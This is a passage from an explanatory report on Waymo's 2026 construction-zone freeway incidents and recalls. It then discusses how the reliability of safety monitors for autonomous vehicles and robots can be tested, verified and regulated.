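| 19 April | 5 (Phoenix) | Temporary limits on freeway driving |
| 18 May | 7 (San Francisco Bay Area) | New limits, then a recall and a software update |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | None reported |
| 9 November | 3 | California ban, national pause and second recall |

In April the cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. In May, cars already on the freeway drove between cones into a closed lane, either because they failed to recognise the construction zone or because they gave too much weight to avoiding something else. A correction aimed at closed ramps would not necessarily prevent this.

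The June update dealt with both causes. It improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and gave the zones higher priority relative to other hazards. The update made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which reduces the harm if the first two measures fail. Waymo also improved its identification of planned zones and enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

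According to the recall, eleven more entries followed between 1 October and 9 November, including a group of three cars on 9 November. Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a state official who dated a group of three cars on US Route 101 to 5 November. These may be two separate groups or one group with conflicting dates.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, and that the DMV concluded they were an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV also cited the car that had tried to pass the police on a freeway. According to Rivers, that car drove briefly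 onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the California halt as the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped the company's freeway rides in the state. On 19 November Waymo filed a second recall, for 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it still had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim measure.

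Waymo stated in its school-bus recall that the defect caused no collisions. According to Claims Journal, the company also said that the closed-lane events behind the November recall caused no collisions or injuries. In the June recall, Waymo mentioned no collisions but did not explicitly rule them out.

Eleven entries are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if one entry in five led to a collision, 11 entries in a row would avoid one about 9 per cent of the time. The DMV judged the cars by the danger to the people, vehicles and equipment in the closed lanes.

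The entries also came in groups. Cars in a fleet with the same software may all misread the same row of cones. The three cars on Route 101 entered the same closure. If they arrived more than a few minutes apart, a warning from the first could have kept the other two out. Such a warning would correct the fleet much faster than a software update, but it would need a reliable way to detect the first car's mistake.

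### Why did the incidents recur?

Unfinished installation of the update can explain some of the school-bus violations. The five that the Austin district recorded after Waymo's assurance happened by 14 November, when some cars had not yet received the update. If Waymo's completion dates are correct, unfinished installation cannot explain the violations in December and January or the freeway entries in October and November.

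Better reporting explains part of the early rise in Austin's count. The district's drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found the violations when the Atlanta incident prompted it to review its footage. But this review went back to the start of the school year, and the cameras recorded incidents both before and after the update. More attention may have increased the number of incidents known to NHTSA, and may even account for the majority after the remedy, but the violations on video did happen. The freeway entries after the June update are also real events, which Waymo reported in its own recall.

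More driving cannot bring back an error that a correction has completely removed, but it can offset a partial correction. If a fix halves the error rate per mile and the fleet drives twice as far, the weekly number of errors stays the same. Waymo's school-bus record in Austin improved despite the fleet's growth. Nobody can make the same comparison for freeways without knowing how many miles the cars drove there before and after the June update. The second freeway recall covers only 16 per cent more vehicles than the first, but it includes the whole fleet, and each car may also have driven further on freeways.

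The two remaining explanations, an incomplete fix and a new cause, are harder to tell apart. At least one school-bus violation had a different cause from the one in the recall. On 12 January the car moved because the remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car's software had concluded it was blocking the bus.

Other causes may also have existed before the August release. Atlanta's schools count nine violations since May 2025, and Austin's count goes back to the first week of classes in August. Waymo dates the first event it attributes to the defect to 22 September. An Austin official told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped before reaching the bus. The recall describes cars that were stopping or had stopped and then moved off too early, so it may not cover those cases. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect,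 fewer than the 19 violations in Austin alone, although some violations may not have led to a citation.

The update may therefore have fixed one cause as designed while others remained. To the engineers, that is a successful repair, but a child crossing in front of the bus is still at risk until the cars reliably stay stopped, whichever part of the software is responsible.

The same difficulty affects the freeway recalls. The second recall has its own number, but that doesn't show that its cause was new. According to Claims Journal, Waymo describes cars that entered a closed lane in unusual circumstances and kept driving in it. The June update should have made the cars better at staying out and slower once inside, so either behavior could point to a weakness in the update. Either could also point to a kind of closure that the update did not cover. The published accounts of the recall do not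 give the causes of the autumn entries or the cars' speeds.

In December 2025 NHTSA requested records that could distinguish between these explanations for the school-bus incidents, including each car's software version, the reasons for its decisions and any remote assistance. The request covered incidents only up to 3 December, so it would have included very few that happened after the remedy. The same kinds of records for later incidents could show whether the old rule about blocking buses was still affecting the cars' decisions.

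The freeway pause protects road workers immediately, but while the cars are off freeways, a week without an entry is no evidence that they have improved. California's restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both its public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo will therefore have to test a remedy in simulation, on closed roads or with a human driver on board before the cars return. The tests could include the lane closures from April, May and the autumn, but passing them would not show how the cars will handle a closure with an unfamiliar layout.

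## How can anyone know that a monitor is good enough?

Like Waymo's freeway remedy, a monitor has to work in situations that nobody has recorded yet. It is harder to test than the software it checks because it matters only when that software fails, which is rare if the software is good.

### Failures that blind the monitor too

Suppose the delivery robot's main software fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses 1 per cent of these failures. If the misses have nothing to do with whatever caused the failures, an uncaught failure happens once in a million hours. But suppose 10 per cent of the failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor. The monitor then misses all of those and 1 per cent of the rest:

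uncaught share = s + (1 − s)m = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

Here, s is the share of failures that also prevent the monitor from detecting them, and m is the share of the remaining failures that the monitor misses. Uncaught failures are now about 11 times as frequent.

| Failures that also blind the monitor (%) | Hours between uncaught failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 503,000 |
| 10 | 92,000 |
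| 50 | 20,000 |

When 10 per cent of failures are shared, a better detector hardly helps. If the monitor caught all the other failures, the interval would rise only from 92,000 to 100,000 hours. Halving the shared failures would raise it to 168,000 hours.

The most obvious cause of shared failure is a shared sensor. If mud covers the camera, neither the main software nor a monitor that uses the same images can detect the kerb. A second camera helps with mud but not with fog or low sun. Shared training data can have the same effect. If the street images contain no wheelchairs, a network and a monitor trained on them may make the same mistake. A shared map can also mislead both. Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of a lane, and a monitor that checked the car's position against that map would have found nothing wrong.

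*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, laser scanners and radars into five groups by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Public data sets of difficult conditions mostly cover weather, so a monitor trained on them has few examples of a slipped mounting or a timing error. Possenti and colleagues also note that software that combines several sensors can hide a faulty one without identifying it. A robot designed to rely on two sensors might therefore drive for weeks with only one working.

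Building the monitor separately does not guarantee that it fails separately. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks to classify small images, including handwritten characters, and varied how much the networks had in common. Even the most different ones, with separate training data, designs and starting weights, made errors with a correlation of about 0.60. If each of two networks is wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then

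chance that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each is wrong on 1 per cent of images, both are wrong on 1 image in 10,000 when their errors are independent, and on about 60 in 10,000 when the correlation between their errors is 0.60.

Gottschalk and colleagues could reduce the average correlation to zero by penalising shared errors during training, but this made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit worked better, though their errors were still not independent. The correlation may differ for road images. Still, an engineer who multiplies two error rates needs evidence that the errors are independent. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) calls for a systematic argument that no situation within the operational design domain makes all the redundant parts fail together.

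### How long a test has to be

If failures occur at a rate of r per hour, the chance of none in n hours is e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. A test of n hours without a failure therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound on r of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Showing that uncaught failures happen no more than once in a million hours takes three million hours of operation without one. A single robot running day and night would need 342 years, and a thousand robots working ten hours a day would need 300 days. One uncaught failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Even a robot whose true rate is one failure in three million hours, three times better than the target, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure.

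Deaths on the road are rarer still. Gottschalk and colleagues started from Germany's 2019 rate of 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 750 million kilometres without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. They also estimated the cost of testing the vision software alone on human-labelled images. They required the cars to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers, allowed vision errors to account for at most half of the remaining risk, and counted one image every ten metres. Even on these favourable assumptions, labelling would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output.

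Testing the main software and the monitor separately saves no time if engineers rely on natural failures. To show that a monitor misses no more than 1 per cent of failures, they need about 300 failures with no miss. If the main software fails once in 10,000 hours, collecting those failures takes three million hours, as long as testing the whole robot.

Engineers can save time only by causing failures themselves, and the test is then only as good as those failures are similar to natural ones. If they corrupt the main software's output but leave the camera clean, the monitor may catch 99 per cent of the failures in the test. But the test would leave out the tenth of natural failures in which a dirty camera blinds the monitor too.

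### What each kind of evidence can establish

A formal proof can cover every case at once, but only under its assumptions. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an obstacle detector for laser scanners that is simple enough to analyse mathematically. It will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The detector will then find anything at least half a metre tall from 40 metres away, but a 30-centimetre object only from 20. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and reaction time is ignored, it can safely drive at up to 72 kilometres per hour where only the taller obstacles occur, but at no more than 51 where the smaller ones might.

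This proof covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. It assumes that the scanner works within its stated limits, that the check never approves an unsafe action, and that the car starts in a state from which it can always reach another safe one. Dirt on the scanner could make the first assumption false, even though the mathematics would still be correct.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification. One common form of verification explores every possible run of a simplified model of the system, and confirms that a rule always holds or produces a run that breaks it. Falsification only searches for a run that breaks the rule. It is good at finding mistakes, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the rule always holds.

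Most testing in simulation resembles falsification. A simulator can test a thousand cases of a child entering the road without endangering anyone, and repeat each case with and without the monitor. But if its fog scatters laser light less than real fog does, every simulated run in fog contains the same error. A million simulated hours therefore can't be counted as a million road hours when applying the rule of three.

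Fault injection adds faults to real or simulated data. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues has 94 routines, of which 41 are for cameras, 27 for laser scanners and 26 for radars. Each fault has four levels of severity and can appear in bursts, and a label on every frame records what is wrong. A tester can measure which faults a monitor catches, how severe they have to be and how long it takes to catch them. The routines imitate a fault's symptoms in the data rather than the physical breakdown, so they can't show how often that breakdown happens. They are most useful for finding failures shared by the main software and the monitor if the tester feeds both the same corrupted images.

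Running a monitor on real trips without letting it act is a good way to measure its false alarm rate. If it raises a false alarm every 50 hours, 100,000 hours of driving give about 2,000, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4 per cent. The same driving contains only about ten real failures. Even if the monitor caught all ten, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses no more than 26 per cent of failures. People also have to review some of the trips without alarms to find the failures the monitor missed.

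Field data from a monitor in full use include real weather, worn parts and shared causes of failure that nobody thought of. But the software changes faster than evidence accumulates. A thousand robots that each work 200 hours a month collect 200,000 hours between monthly updates. If no failure occurs in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 67,000 hours. Engineers can include data from earlier months only if they can argue that the updates since then did not make the robot worse.

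Hodge and colleagues describe how such evidence fits together in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by documents, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. People other than the developers should test the trained component on data not used to train it. After release, the monitor should also record when an assumption in the safety case turns out to be false. If the argument depends on ramps never being icy and the robots report ice every January, the argument needs correcting even if none of the robots has slipped.

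All these tests have to measure the right things. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measurements: the danger a monitor removes, the danger that remains, and the working time lost because of the monitor. It also weights errors by their consequences, since failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement usually matters less than failing to detect one in the road. Lost working time has to be included because, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out, a monitor that rejects every input makes a network perfectly safe but useless.

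### A simple monitor, a learned one or a better policy?

Bansal, Lui Sha and colleagues apply the reasoning behind Simplex to obstacle detection, arguing for a simple monitor that engineers can verify. They consider trained components inherently unverifiable, because good average results do not rule out rare and unexpected faults. Copies of similar software can share design errors, so they reject these as a safeguard and prefer a different algorithm or kind of sensor.

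An earlier version of the design could respond only by stopping the car completely, which could substantially reduce performance even when the trained software was working correctly. In the new version, the monitor first sends the trained software the limit its plan would break, so that the software can produce another plan. The monitor stops the car only if the second plan also fails the check.

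The new version also lets the monitor use lane boundaries found by a trained network, so that it need not stop for, say, a van parked beside the lane. Safety standards normally forbid monitors from relying on such unverifiable information. Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which the monitor can use it and still keep the original guarantee. One kind of information they consider comes from a function that is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither function uses the other's output. Both may still use the same sensor, so a dirty lens could make both fail.

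Ferreira and colleagues argue for monitors that can interpret a scene. A car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a laser scanner alone can't distinguish the two. In their view, only machine learning can supply this information in uncontrolled settings such as streets. But they also call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors because it makes them reliable, and a monitor with its own large network isn't simple.

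*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a learned monitor based on fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true, such as "fairly dark". People can read the rules to see which conditions make the vision software unreliable. On the driving data used, the monitor improved safety more than other current monitors while keeping the vehicle available. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) describes a monitor that predicts whether the whole system is about to break a safety requirement, instead of flagging every wrong answer from one component. Companies often buy components from other firms, so a monitor that needs only a component's inputs and outputs has an advantage.

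A third option is to make the policy itself safer. Manganaris and colleagues survey ways to build safety rules into training, though they do not argue against monitors. One method scores how well a movement follows a rule. If the rule is to stay at least 0.5 metres from people for the next ten seconds, a movement that gets no closer than 0.7 metres scores 0.2, and one that gets as close as 0.4 metres scores −0.1. Training can then favour movements with higher scores. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) recommends both making models more robust, to widen the safety margin, and using error detection for the remaining failures.

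In Recova's results, further training helped the robots far more than the recovery loop did, which makes this option attractive. But a better policy offers no protection when it fails. It may also increase the share of failures that the monitor can't detect, if engineers remove the easy failures first and leave the unusual ones.

Which option prevents the most harm depends on how the machine fails. Suppose it has 100 dangerous failures in a million hours. In 60 it heads for a solid obstacle, and in 40 it misreads the situation, for example by passing a stopped school bus on a clear road. A simple obstacle monitor that caught all 60 would leave 40. A learned monitor that caught 80 per cent of each kind would leave 20, and a policy that failed half as often would leave 50. If 90 of the failures involved solid obstacles, the simple monitor would leave 10, the fewest of the three.

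To settle the question for a particular machine, engineers would have to record the causes of its real failures, then test all three options on the same new situations, including faults in the shared sensors, and count the trips each option interrupts. None of these sources reports such a comparison. Where the budget allows both monitors, the simple one is the better base for hazards that a scanner can measure, because its limits are known in advance. But it would not have raised an alarm at the school buses in Austin, so a road vehicle also needs some check on what the objects it detects mean.

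### What standards and rules require

Several voluntary standards cover different parts of the problem. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard first issued in 2017, describes how to keep a complex function within safe bounds by monitoring it and switching to a trusted backup, much as Simplex does. UL 4600, first issued in 2020, covers autonomous products and calls for a safety case that includes evidence from operation, but it doesn't prescribe one kind of monitor. ISO 34503, from 2023, gives engineers a common way to describe an operational design domain. This helps them write limits that can be checked, though a limit on rain is of little use if the car can't measure rain.

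ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a network misreading a scene in fog. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and weather to ISO 21448. A combined fault, such as a failed lens heater on a frosty morning, involves both, so two teams each working through one standard could overlook it.

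*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding requirements for the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It is in force, with amendments consolidated on 24 March 2026. Its original text requires a vehicle to recognise the limits of its operational design domain, including rain, fog, light and road markings, to anticipate leaving that domain, and to diagnose its own faults. If the vehicle reaches a limit or can no longer drive, it must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

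These requirements set no maximum share of missed faults. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and how well careful people drive. After a crash, the vehicle must not resume normal operation until it is confirmed to be in a safe state, but its own self-checks can provide that confirmation. A self-check that relied on the same wrong position estimate as Cruise's software could therefore give a false confirmation.

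The United Nations has finished two sets of rules with a wider reach. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) report in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the UN's vehicle-rules body adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026. The regulation does not automatically become national law. Each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

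A companion text, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approvals that countries recognise from one another. It is not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object.

The global rules require a safety case, which manufacturers must support with simulation, controlled tests and real-world data because no single method is sufficient (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). Manufacturers must also keep monitoring their vehicles after approval and report safety-related incidents and failures. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft sets no numerical performance thresholds and requires no particular technology, so a manufacturer may choose a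 simple monitor, a learned one or both. If a manufacturer claims one uncaught failure in a million hours, the approval authority will itself have to ask how the manufacturer ruled out shared causes of failure.

China has chosen a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It also reports that the working group responsible for the UN texts plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.
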